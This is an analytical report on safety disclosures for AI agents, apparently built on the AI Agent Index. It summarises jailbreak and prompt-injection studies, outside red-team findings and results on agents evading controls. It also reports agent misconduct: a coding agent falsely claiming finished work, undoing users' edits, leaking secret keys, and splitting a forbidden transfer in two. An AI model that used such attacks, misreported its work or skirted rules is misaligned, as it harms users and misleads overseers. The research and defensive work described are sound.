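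The most obvious problem with the comparison is that 18 of the 67 systems in the 2024 index were academic projects, and none of the 30 in the 2025 index are. Few university groups would have a safety policy, so removing them raises the share of systems with one even if no company changes anything. The 2024 totals still give an upper limit on the share for companies. If all 13 systems with a safety policy came from companies, then 13 of the 49 company systems had one, or 27%. If some of the 13 were academic, the share was lower. The same calculation works for the other two rows.

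| What was public | 2024, all 67 systems | 2024, highest possible share of the 49 company systems | 2025, 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 19% | 27% | 50% |
| Internal safety evaluations | 7% | 10% | 17% |
| External testing | 9% | 12% | 10% (strict count) |

The missing academic projects alone cannot explain the rise in safety policies, since the share nearly doubled even on the most generous assumption about 2024. Internal evaluations rose less, from at most 10% to 17%, and both figures represent five systems. Two fewer agents with results in 2025 would have eliminated the difference. For external testing, the 2025 share is within the range that companies could already have reached in 2024.

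The mix of companies also changed, which weakens the evidence that policies became more common. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made at least six of the 67 systems in 2024, or about a tenth, and ten of the 30 in 2025. All three now publish safety frameworks. If all their entries counted as having a policy in both years, the share among other companies' entries rose from at most 16% (seven of 43 systems) to 25% (five of 20 agents). Two fewer agents with policies in 2025 would erase that increase. Much of the jump to 50% could come from the larger share of agents made by three companies that were already publishing policies.

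The questions changed too. The 2024 index had a question about safety policies, while the 2025 index had one about an "AI safety/trust framework", which may not be the same thing. The 2025 rules for tests were probably stricter, which could hide some real progress. They generally excluded tests of a model alone, which had filled some of the best 2024 entries, such as the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the four agents with partial information on outside testing are also counted, the 2025 share is 23% instead of 10%, about twice the highest possible share for companies in 2024. Whether outside testing "barely moved" therefore depends on what counts as a test.

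A better comparison would follow the same products over both years. This is difficult with the two indexes because SWE-agent, Devin and Google's Mariner, all in the 2024 index, were candidates for 2025 but not among the final 30. The 2025 index therefore doesn't show whether Devin's developer had published a safety test in the meantime.

The two indexes allow a rough comparison for some developers. At the end of 2024, the team had found no safety evaluation for Google's Mariner. A year later, Google had an agent-specific system card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which has a similar purpose. OpenAI's entry for o1 in the 2024 index relied on a system card for a family of models, and by the end of 2025 the company had also published cards for ChatGPT Agent and Codex. These are modest steps by companies that were already ahead of most others, but they are changes in reporting that don't depend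 on which agents the researchers chose to count.

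## Why does a safety report on the underlying model not cover the agent?

The 2025 index generally does not count tests of a model alone. This affects its totals a good deal, because most of the 30 agents run on another company's model, and that company has usually published a system card for it. If the card also covered the agent, many of the safety fields would be empty mostly because of this rule. Experiments suggest that the card covers only part of what can go wrong with an agent, though a larger part than the rule implies.

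### One model in three products

A system card describes a model as its maker tested it, before another company built an agent around it. The agent's behavior depends on the tools, memory and permissions that the builder adds, which the model's maker usually knows nothing about. Nearly all the agents in the index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues found that only the large AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models, and that most chat agents rely on the base model's documentation instead of having their own safety document.

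*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, distinguishes model evaluations from agent evaluations. A model evaluation assesses a model's response to a prompt, while an agent evaluation assesses a system made up of the model, the scaffolding (which many researchers call the "harness") and the environment it works in. Changing the scaffolding or the environment produces a different system, even if the model stays the same.

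Suppose the same GPT model ran inside three products from the 2025 index: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet browser, and HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to automate sales and customer work. ChatGPT Agent and Breeze do run on OpenAI models, though not necessarily the same version. Comet's use of a GPT model is an assumption made for the comparison.

| Product | What the product adds to the model | What a card for the model alone could not test |
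|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | A virtual computer run by OpenAI, with limited network access; user approves sensitive steps such as checkout | Whether the agent reliably stops before paying, and whether the virtual computer contains its mistakes |
| Comet | Direct access to the user's browser; the agent carries on without approval once started | What a malicious web page could make the agent do in services connected to the browser |
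| Breeze | Access to a company's internal databases; customers set permissions and can let events trigger the agent | Whether an agent that a customer has set up damages records while nobody is watching |

The model's card could have covered some risks for all three products. OpenAI could test whether the model gives dangerous instructions, makes things up, or can be jailbroken with known methods. It could also connect the model to sample tools and measure how often the model obeys instructions hidden in their output. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 reports roughly this test. These results would be useful to HubSpot and Perplexity.

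However, the results would not show how much damage a failure could do. Security researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet in 2025, including one that could extract data from connected services. Even if the model obeyed hidden instructions equally often in all three products, the consequences would be different in a browser connected to someone's email than in a closed virtual computer. OpenAI largely closed this gap for ChatGPT Agent by testing the product and publishing a separate card for it, but it could not have tested permissions that a HubSpot customer had yet to choose.

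### The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

Models behaved worse with tools than without them in the best-known early comparison, which strengthens the argument so far. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) wrote 100 harmful tasks for a web-browsing agent and matched each one to a request for a chatbot. For example, the chatbot request might be to write a deceptive email, and the agent task to write and send it. The team built 40 imitation websites so that most of the tasks could not harm anyone.

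Given 100 harmful requests, GPT-4o attempted 12 as a chatbot and 74 as a browser agent. When people reworded the requests to get around refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98, and an agent running on OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63.

The paper later appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, as *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*. Its figures are dated, since the models are from 2024. The two versions of each task also differed slightly, because the team had to add details so that an agent could finish it unaided. GPT-4o, which judged the results, made mistakes in both directions, but the team checked by hand and thought the errors too few to change the conclusion. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) includes a similar result from Chiang and colleagues, whose web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, all of which the same model had refused as a chatbot.

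*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the most tightly controlled comparison from that year, kept the model and the request the same and changed only the text around the request. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, refused 58% of harmful requests in the chatbot format but 3% in the agent format.

To find the cause, the team added the agent's text in stages and looked at the model's internal state. They subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and called the result the "refusal direction". They then scored each new request by how far it lay in that direction. They used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated harmful from harmless requests. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

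For Llama, the value was 0.927 in the chatbot format. It was 0.933 after the team added a description of the agent's role, 0.891 after they added instructions on using tools, and 0.740 after they added the specifications of the tools themselves. A chatbot prompt padded to about the same length still scored 0.916, so length was not the reason for the drop. The two other small models the team examined, from Alibaba and Mistral, followed the same pattern.

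Surprisingly, what the tools did hardly mattered. Agents usually receive tool specifications in a structured, code-like format. Rewriting the same information as plain text brought Llama back up to 0.885, while keeping the format but replacing the words with nonsense left it at 0.776. Pan and colleagues suggest that training taught models to associate this format with taking action. They also built a safeguard that first checks each request against a plain-text description of the tools, which raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%.

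This is good evidence that testing a model as a chatbot can miss something important about how the same model behaves in an agent. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in current products, because the detailed analysis used small models, and larger commercial ones may be less affected. It also suggests a fairly cheap remedy, though this helps only companies that test their agents and discover the problem.

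Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, report an even larger change. They told two older open models that no bank transfer could exceed $1,000 and that splitting a larger one was forbidden. In one example, the chatbot refused to move $2,000, but the agent, which had a transfer tool, sent $1,000 twice. Llama 3.1 broke the rules, or tried to, in 63% of ordinary cases and 85% of cases with ambiguously worded requests.

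The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the chatbot runs could only show what the models said. Mistral 7B also gave advice that broke the rules in 18% of cases in two of the five groups of prompts, although the paper's abstract claims that both models complied perfectly in words. Still, the experiment shows that a model's written refusal does not reliably predict what it will do once it has the tool.

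It is less certain whether current models refuse in words and act anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools in six fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. Across 17,420 runs, every model sometimes refused in its final message after it had already tried the forbidden action. *RAIL Guard* (2026) found only one such case in 1,600 runs, and suggests that newer models, different scenarios or a stricter definition could explain the difference. The failure may therefore be fairly rare.

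Cartagena and Teixeira also varied the standing instructions that an agent receives before any request, which urged caution, encouraged tool use, or did neither. The share of runs without a forbidden action changed by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and by 57 for the most sensitive. This result matters more for system cards than their other one because, in a real product, the agent's builder writes those instructions, usually after the model's maker has finished testing.

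### Unsafe results from harmless requests

Most of these experiments test whether an agent will go along with something it should refuse, but ordinary requests can go wrong too. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 356 workplace tasks with real tools, including a command line, files, a browser and a messaging system. The tasks ran in a sandbox with local copies of workplace websites. All seven models used the OpenHands scaffolding, and there was no chatbot version for comparison.

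Agents behaved unsafely in 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (OpenAI's o3-mini) of the tasks in which they reached the risky point. These percentages exclude the 35% to 49% of tasks in which the agents failed at an earlier step, often by getting lost on a website. Agents behaved unsafely in roughly 30% to 41% of all tasks.

The true figures may well be higher. GPT-4.1, which judged the runs, marked 36% of a sample of GPT-4o's runs as unsafe, whereas human raters marked 72%. It also overestimated how often the agents had failed early. Failing early doesn't make an agent safe in any useful sense, and a more capable model might reach the risky point more often.

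Claude Sonnet 3.7 acted unsafely in 30% of tasks where the user was openly malicious, but in about 86% of those where the request was harmless. In one harmless task, an agent running on GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a project's code because that was the easiest way to make the code work. Several models also made a private code repository public when a fired employee asked them to.

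A test of refusals could not have predicted the mistake with the key, because the request contained nothing to refuse. The agent needed to notice a danger in its surroundings, such as who could read the code. A model's developer can test for this judgment in a sample workplace, but the results depend partly on how closely it resembles the places where customers use the agent.

### How much depends on the scaffolding

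Studies from 2026 disagree on how much scaffoldings differ in their effect on a model's behavior. If every scaffolding changed that behavior in about the same way, the model's maker could test the model once in a typical agent and every other company could use the results.

The best evidence that the model affects an agent's safety more than the scaffolding does comes from *ShellBench* (2026), a set of 100 everyday tasks. Researchers ran eleven models in each of five kinds of scaffolding, along with some other combinations, for a total of 53,100 runs. Among the eleven models, the choice of model accounted for 75.5% of the variation in how often runs failed a safety check, and the choice of scaffolding for 4.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed a safety check in 9.4% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24.4%. The failure rates of Codex, the safest scaffolding, and Claude Code, the least safe, were 3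 percentage points apart, and the gap nearly disappeared among runs that produced files.

*HarnessRisk* (2026), by contrast, tested 14 combinations of model and scaffolding and found that attacks succeeded more than four times as often against the same model in one scaffolding as in another. The ranking of models also changed, with GLM-5.2 the safest in Nanobot and MiniMax M3 the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. In 59% of OpenClaw runs, the agent did the job but caused a safety problem along the way.

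The results of *HarnessRisk* and *ShellBench* probably differ largely because their tasks differ. *HarnessRisk* covers the stages where scaffolding has the most control, such as setting up an agent, adding new abilities and saving information for later. Every scaffolding did worst at the setup stage. *ShellBench* tasks are closer to everyday work, where the model makes more of the decisions. A vendor whose agent mostly summarizes documents might reasonably rely on the *ShellBench* result, but doing so would be risky for a vendor whose customers install add-ons and store passwords.

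Other studies also leave open how well a model's safety results predict an agent's. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues with 750 tasks for robot-like agents, in which the agent's design affected safety more than its model did. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, the choice of scaffolding mattered more for strong models than for weak ones. If that holds generally, the model's own results could become a worse guide to the agent's safety as models improve, but one benchmark is weak evidence of a trend.

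More capable scaffolding isn't always safer, either. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026), GPT-5.4 completed more tasks in Codex than in OpenClaw but got a lower safety score because it took many more actions. Products also differ in the controls they put around a model. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that some had essentially no safety controls while others had several layers. Claude Code has three layers, but its background agents, which work out of the user's sight, have only two. When one of these agents attempts an action that would normally require the user's permission, Claude Code refuses it.

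*ShellBench* tested every model as an agent with tools, so its finding that the model matters most would support relying on a system card with good agent tests. The finding gives no reason to think that a model's refusals in conversation predict how it will handle someone's files.

### Who could report what

Different parties control different parts of an agent. The model provider trains the model and decides what to test before release, but it usually can't see what other companies connect to it. The agent builder chooses the tools, standing instructions and approval steps, but it can't inspect the model's internals. A business customer decides which data the agent can reach and what triggers it. Outside developers supply tools the agent may use, and may not know which agents use them.

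Each company involved in an agent has a plausible reason to leave the safety report to another. The model provider can truthfully say that it doesn't know how other companies use its model. The builder can point to the provider's system card and, if it sells to businesses, leave many of the safeguards to its customers. The customer can assume that the provider and the builder have tested the product, and the maker of an outside tool can say that it never built an agent.

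Staufer and colleagues warn that no single company is clearly responsible, and that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. Their clearest example is HubSpot's Breeze. HubSpot can't anticipate every use customers will find for an agent, and customers can't inspect the model. Breeze also picks the OpenAI model automatically, so customers may not know which system card to read.

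OpenAI has a much better view of ChatGPT Agent because it controls the model and the scaffolding and can see how people use the product. It can therefore write a safety report on the agent more easily, and has less excuse for not having one. But like every other developer in the index, OpenAI has little control over outside tools.

Those tools can be a serious weak point. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested agents with risky third-party add-ons. The agents' average safety score was 75% for add-ons that tried to send data elsewhere, but 28% for add-ons that interfered with the agent's own controls, a danger the agents seldom recognized. A model provider can test how well a model generally recognizes bad add-ons, and a builder can restrict which ones its agent accepts, but neither can report on add-ons that haven't been published yet.

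### What a few shared models make easier

As Staufer and colleagues acknowledge, the industry's dependence on a few models has an advantage for safety testing, because evaluators can concentrate on those models instead of starting over with every product. If OpenAI makes GPT models better at ignoring hidden instructions, agents from HubSpot and other companies should benefit without those companies doing anything.

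There is decent evidence that including good agent tests in system cards would have a large benefit. In *V³AST-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max each had a 97.2% pass rate on harmless versions of the tasks. Both ran in Codex, yet the success rates of attacks on them differed by 39.3 percentage points. A company choosing between these models by ability alone would not see that difference, but a system card with good agent tests could reveal it.

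This answers part of the objection to model-only reporting. Results about the model's own tendencies can apply to the agent, provided that the provider tested the model with tools and not only in conversation. But the model's card can't cover approval steps, connected accounts or customer settings, because these didn't exist when the provider ran its tests. In the imagined comparison above, very good results in the GPT model's card would suggest that Comet is less likely to obey a malicious page, but they wouldn't show a Comet user what happens when it does.

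Many agents run on the same few models, so an update that makes one of those models less safe can affect many products at once. Staufer and colleagues list such a "safety regression" alongside price changes and outages as a risk of this dependence. A builder that never tests its own agent is unlikely to notice the change. Where customers can choose the model, as in many business agents, a builder that does test its agent will have to repeat the tests for several models or say which ones it did not test.

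Testing combinations of models and scaffolding is feasible. *ShellBench* tested 55 in its main comparison, and a public evaluator could do something similar with the most popular models and scaffolding. Customers can set up business agents in too many ways for anyone to test them all, but builders could start with the default settings and the most permissive ones. In its 328 cases, *HarnessSafe* (2026) ran each combination of model and scaffolding with the loosest settings that the product allows for unattended use.

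A builder that relies on another company's model could therefore cite the provider's system card for the risks the provider tested, rather than repeat the whole card. It could then name the model version, list the tools and permissions it has added, and publish its own test results for the default and loosest settings. For a company like HubSpot, this would take much less work than OpenAI's report on ChatGPT Agent, and it would cover the parts of HubSpot's agent that OpenAI cannot test.

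## What did the large AI laboratories report about their agents?

The large AI laboratories reported on their agents unevenly. OpenAI's July 2025 report on ChatGPT Agent was thorough. It covered tests of how the agent handled purchases, emails and malicious web pages, and included several results that were worse than those for OpenAI's previous agent. Most of the laboratories' other agents had no report like this.

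### Four cards or two?

Staufer and colleagues count four agent-specific system cards in one place and two in another. The difference is probably that the lower count includes only separate documents, while the higher one includes every agent with some published tests of agentic behavior. ChatGPT Agent has its own document, but most of OpenAI's reports on Codex are addenda to the card for a general model, and the tests cited for Claude Code are in Anthropic's card for the model Opus 4.5.

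Neither count fits the documents very well. Codex belongs on the shorter list because OpenAI's first addendum on Codex is entirely about that product, and one of the later reports, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), isn't called an addendum. The case for including Claude Code on the longer list is weaker, because the index cites no safety report about Claude Code itself.

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a version of Google's Gemini model for operating a browser. Staufer and colleagues mention its card but give no results from it. ChatGPT Agent and Codex are therefore the clearest cases of a developer publishing tests of its agent.

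### How ChatGPT Agent works

ChatGPT Agent can book appointments, shop and make slideshows. It uses a virtual computer with a browser and a terminal, and it can connect to services such as Google Drive. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry puts it at autonomy levels L2 to L4 because the user can take over the browser and hand it back, while the agent sometimes continues if the user doesn't answer its questions.

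OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before it takes an action with outside effects, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites, such as a bank or an email account, OpenAI turns on "watch mode", which pauses the agent when the user stops paying attention or leaves the conversation. At launch, OpenAI switched off the agent's memory so that attackers couldn't steal data from it, and limited the terminal's downloads to images and certain datasets.

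OpenAI signs ChatGPT Agent's web requests with a private key, and websites can check the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes. The same request may carry a browser label that looks like ordinary Chrome, so a website that ignores the signature could mistake the agent for a person. The signature identifies the agent but doesn't show that the user approved what it is doing.

### What OpenAI tested

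OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) begins with the tests the company generally runs on its models, which cover forbidden content, jailbreaks, made-up answers and bias. The agent's model, which is in the same family as o3, scored about the same as o3 on jailbreaks. It answered 91.4% of a set of simple factual questions correctly, compared with 95.4% for o3 with web access. OpenAI found that some of the apparent mistakes came from flaws in the answer key, which the agent's more thorough research exposed.

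The more useful results cover the agent's own work. For several of them, OpenAI also published scores for Operator, its earlier browser agent, which had run on two different models.

| What the agent should do | ChatGPT Agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore irrelevant instructions on pages in its visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Avoid leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
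| Avoid fetching private data and then leaking it | 67% | 58% | 75% |
| Ask the user before relevant actions | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 92% | 98% |

ChatGPT Agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator in every row except the first, and the attacks in the third row succeeded about a third of the time. A company that wanted only to advertise its product would probably have left this table out. The table is much more informative than a statement that the agent has "defenses against prompt injection".

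The first three rows measure only the model's behavior. They leave out the automated monitors, the confirmations and watch mode, all of which could stop an attack that has fooled the model. OpenAI also based these tests on situations that its red team had found, so they are presumably harder than ordinary browsing. The real product should therefore do better than 67%, but the card has no figure for how often attacks get through all the protections together.

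The confirmation results are closer to what a user would experience. ChatGPT Agent asked for permission in 100% of tests that involved completing a financial transaction or changing who can edit a document, and in 99.9% of tests that involved sending important messages. The overall figure was 91%, which OpenAI believes is too low because the test wrongly marked many correct cases as failures. These results are reassuring, though an attack that leaks data without buying or sending anything might not trigger a confirmation.

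The card doesn't give the number of test cases for most of these percentages. It does for two manual checks, in which the agent passed all 8 tests on accidentally sharing private data and all 10 on refusing to make decisions about things like housing or credit from sensitive personal information. An agent that fails 10% or even 20% of the time could still pass all 8 tests, so the first check could catch only a fairly common problem.

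OpenAI also tested the product for more serious risks. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It had people without a biology background answer questions about making biological weapons. With search engines alone, they scored an average of 44.7% on one quiz and 37.8% on another. With the agent as well, they scored 50.5% and 36.9%. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a moderate one is still possible. In hacking tests, the agent performed about as well as o3, and it could not complete either of two simulated network attacks without being given part of the solution.

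### Who tested it from outside

The index entry names only one outside tester for OpenAI, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, but OpenAI's card also describes testing by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Eight people from SecureBio tried a version of the agent that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. On ten hard biology questions that depend on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Partway through the testing, the agent apparently changed and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of a long search, and on two other sets of questions it scored below o3. Tests before release often have this problem because the developer may still be changing the product.

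The UK institute had access to non-public information, including the text of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It found seven "universal" attacks, each of which could get around the biological safeguards for many different requests. The first rounds of testing used o3 and an earlier set of safeguards, but the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says it fixed all seven. FAR.AI tested the agent for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses, but thought it resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models.

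Nearly all of this testing by named organizations was about biology. OpenAI also hired several security organizations to attempt prompt injections, but it didn't name them or describe their findings, because it didn't want to help future attackers. That concern is reasonable, but OpenAI could have published success rates without explaining the attacks. As a result, users can read a good deal about how outsiders tested the agent's knowledge of viruses but very little about how they tested its handling of malicious websites, which is more relevant to a task like booking a hotel. OpenAI has separately described working with CAISI in July 2025 to find and fix security flaws in its agents, including ChatGPT Agent, which provides a little of the missing information.

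Staufer and colleagues count three agents with documented outside testing, including ChatGPT but not ChatGPT Agent, which has a separate entry. That entry names SecureBio, so the team either combined the two products in this count or missed one. The true figure is probably at least four, but the extra agent wouldn't add another company to the list.

The card's July results may have been out of date by the end of 2025. ChatGPT Agent's index entry for that time lists GPT-5.1, two versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o as the available models. The list may have come from ChatGPT as a whole, but if OpenAI had moved the agent to one of these models by then, the card described an earlier version of the product.

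### Codex: a new report for each model

OpenAI has instead published a new document on Codex for each new model. The *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), published in May, covers the original cloud version of Codex. It ran on codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained for programming, and worked in a closed container with no internet access.

The May addendum lists four risks specific to the product: a user could ask for malicious software, a hidden instruction could mislead the agent, the agent could write bad code, or it could falsely claim to have finished a task. In OpenAI's own tests, codex-1 refused 97% to 98% of requests related to malware and ignored 98% of prompt injections in the Codex environment.

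The fourth risk shows especially well what a chatbot test would miss. Early versions of the agent often claimed to have completed impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. OpenAI then trained the model on tasks with missing files and penalized it for reporting work it had not done. The share of test cases in which the agent correctly admitted that it couldn't finish rose from 15% to 85%. Users would still have to check its work, because it didn't admit this in the remaining 15%.

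OpenAI reused its o3 assessment of the most severe risks. It argued that the extra training had not changed the model's abilities much, citing similar scores on SWE-bench. The argument is plausible, but as a result the addendum contains no new tests of hacking or biology. It also names no outside testers.

By the end of 2025, people could run Codex on their own computers and let it use the internet. OpenAI's September *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) covers a model available both locally and in the cloud. In May, OpenAI had warned that an agent running on a user's computer could accidentally destroy data. Its December *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) includes a test for this risk.

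Codex models were more likely to try something destructive, such as undoing the user's changes, when a user edited files while Codex was working on them. OpenAI trained the new model, GPT-5.2-Codex, with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded it for preserving those edits. It avoided destructive actions in 76% of the test cases, compared with 75% for the previous model and 66% for the one released in September. OpenAI's sandbox would not help much here, because it lets Codex edit the user's project, which contains the files at risk.

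The December addendum also shows why a report on the general model is a poor substitute for a report on the agent. On requests involving hacking, GPT-5.2-Codex followed OpenAI's rules in 92.1% of cases taken from real use, compared with 96.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the general model. On artificial cases, the rates were 93.9% and 99.3%. Someone who read only the card for GPT-5.2 would have expected Codex to be slightly safer than it was. OpenAI also included the usual tests of harmful conversation but did not believe they reflected the real risks of a coding model.

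The AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry cites an addendum whose wording and page numbers match the December addendum, and lists the security company Irregular as an outside tester. Irregular's tests covered finding and exploiting software flaws, simulated attacks on networks, and evading detection. If the index had relied on the May addendum, the field for outside testing would probably have been empty. Like the biology tests of ChatGPT Agent, these tests mostly measured how much the agent could help an attacker, and less whether it might harm its own user.

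### What eight filled fields prove

The index filled in all eight safety fields for Claude Code, seven for ChatGPT Agent and six for Codex, even though OpenAI had published much more about testing those two products specifically than the index cites for Claude Code.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fields filled | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Empty fields | Known incidents | Known incidents; bug bounty | None |
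| Main source for test results | Its own system card | Addendum for a Codex model | Card for the model Opus 4.5 |
| Outside tester in the entry | SecureBio | Irregular | Gray Swan (a benchmark) |
| Sandbox | Remote virtual computer | On by default | Optional |

Apart from the incident field, the only gap for either OpenAI agent is the missing bug bounty for Codex. The index's entry for ChatGPT Agent lists OpenAI's general bug bounty, and if the annotators had counted it for Codex too, both agents would have had seven fields filled.

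A filled field shows that the annotators found relevant public information, and most of the 30 agents had much less of it. It doesn't show that a safeguard is on, so someone comparing only the filled fields would miss some differences between agents. For example, Claude Code's sandbox is optional, whereas Codex runs commands in one unless the user allows otherwise. According to the AI Agent Index, Claude Code also has an auto-approve mode in which it can take many steps without asking for approval.

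Claude Code's entry also doesn't establish that its information is about Claude Code. Some of the listed protections, such as blocked websites and a confirmation before purchases, would make more sense for an agent that browses the web than for one that edits code in a terminal. The annotators may have taken them from a description of Claude's other products. Anthropic may well have used coding tasks that resemble Claude Code's work in the agentic misuse section of the Opus 4.5 card, but the entry doesn't record whether the tests included Claude Code's own tools, instructions and permissions.

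Finally, a filled field can contain good or bad news. Claude Code's incident field, for example, lists an espionage campaign. Claude Code's eight filled fields are good evidence that Anthropic documents its product carefully, but weak evidence that Claude Code is safer than ChatGPT Agent or Codex.

### Products from the same companies without a card

Seven of the ten agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had no agent-specific card, or six if the card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use counts for one of Google's three agents. A lack of resources or expertise can't explain the missing cards, since OpenAI had already shown it could write one.

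ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, is the most surprising omission. Its agent mode clicks and types in the user's own browser, with access to the same data as the user, while ChatGPT Agent works on a separate computer. Much of the testing of ChatGPT Agent's model may still apply, but a successful attack on Atlas could reach more of what the user has open. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, an OpenAI blog post from December 2025, called the browser agent a higher-value target and described an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for weaknesses so the company can fix them. The post is useful and may reflect more testing than some system cards do, but it is narrower than a system card because it covers only one risk.

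OpenAI also said little about Agent Builder, which lets companies set up their own agents. Staufer and colleagues found that, like the platforms from Salesforce and Zapier, it offered optional guardrails but little information about built-in protection. OpenAI has a reasonable excuse, because customers design these agents, but that excuse doesn't apply to Atlas or to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which work more or less the same way for everyone.

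Companies can also set up Gemini Enterprise agents to run without any human involvement, and Gemini Enterprise was one of the eight agents with a known incident or reported weakness. According to Staufer and colleagues, Google and Microsoft have better general reporting than most developers. But neither company had documented outside testing for any of its agents in the index, and Microsoft had no agent-specific card either.

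The large laboratories therefore seem to decide product by product whether to write a report. OpenAI wrote one when it launched a new kind of agent and when it trained a special model for Codex. It is less clear why it did not write one for Atlas. Perhaps OpenAI saw Atlas as a new way to use an agent it had already tested, which would be the same reasoning other companies use when they rely on a model's card.

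### Reporting in 2026

OpenAI continued to publish separate cards for Codex models in early 2026. Its February card for GPT-5.3-Codex covered internet access and the risk of destroying data, as OpenAI had in December. That made at least five reports on Codex in about nine months. This practice deals fairly well with the problem of outdated results. It is easier for Codex than for most agents because OpenAI trains a model specifically for it, so a report on the model is largely a report on the product.

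OpenAI has also added more agent tests to the cards for its general models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the company updated its GPT-5.6 card on 3 August with new results on prompt injection. An automated attacker named GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of attempts when it attacked GPT-5.6 Sol directly through chat. When the malicious instructions were in content that an agent was processing, such as an email, a web page or a code repository, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against the other two versions, Terra and Luna.

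The rate for hidden instructions was about 75 times the rate for direct attacks, so a card that reported only the chat result would have made the model look much safer for use in an agent than it was. The figures are far lower than the 33% failure rate in the hardest browser test of ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but the difference doesn't measure progress because OpenAI used different attacks. Even a rate of 3% or 4% could be serious for an agent that reads hundreds of emails a day, if many of them were malicious.

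These results are for three models, not products. A company building on GPT-5.6 could reasonably cite them, but they don't show how often ChatGPT Agent or Atlas would ask the user before acting on a hidden instruction. OpenAI had at least partly measured this for ChatGPT Agent a year earlier. The better agent tests in OpenAI's cards also don't show that Anthropic or Google made the same change.

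## What did startups and business software vendors report?

By the end of 2025, startups and business software vendors had published very few safety tests of their agents. Perplexity had published research on one kind of attack but no results for its own browser, and there was almost no safety information about Manus. Business vendors such as HubSpot mostly published evidence that they protect their customers' data. Buyers need that evidence, but it doesn't show how an agent behaves.

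### Perplexity's Comet

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, released it in July 2025 and advertised it for "everything that can be delegated", from sorting an inbox to ordering groceries. The agent works in the user's own browser, where they are probably already signed in to email and shopping sites.

The AI Agent Index rates Comet at L4 to L5, the top of the autonomy scale. The annotators couldn't decide between the two levels because they never saw Comet ask for approval. Staufer and colleagues write that users can't get involved while Comet works, but according to its entry in the index, users can watch a record of its actions and pause or stop it at any time, though they can't easily correct it partway through. A stop button is much less useful to people who delegate a task so they can do something else than to people watching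 the screen.

Four of Comet's eight safety fields contain information. Perplexity describes defenses against prompt injection, names prompt injection as the risk it evaluated, and runs a bug bounty. The fourth field, on incidents, includes a finding by Brave, the maker of a rival browser, that malicious web pages could inject instructions into Comet. It also includes criticism of a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer, outside the browser. The annotators found no safety framework and nothing on sandboxing, internal test results, outside testing or benchmarks.

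Everything specific that Perplexity reported about Comet's safety therefore concerned attackers. But an agent can also make harmful mistakes without an attacker, such as deleting the wrong email or spending too much on groceries. OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT Agent asks permission before such actions. The annotators found no similar figure for Comet, which seems to ask much less often.

Perplexity was also vague about how Comet identifies itself to websites. Its requests come from the user's home internet address, and outsiders report that it uses the same browser label as Chrome. Perplexity argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for someone, so they needn't obey rules written for crawlers. Amazon objected that Comet didn't identify itself as an agent, and sued. Amazon has its own reasons to keep out other companies' shopping agents, but if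 a shop can't recognize Comet, it can't distinguish the agent's mistakes from the customer's choices.

### A detector, but no test of the browser

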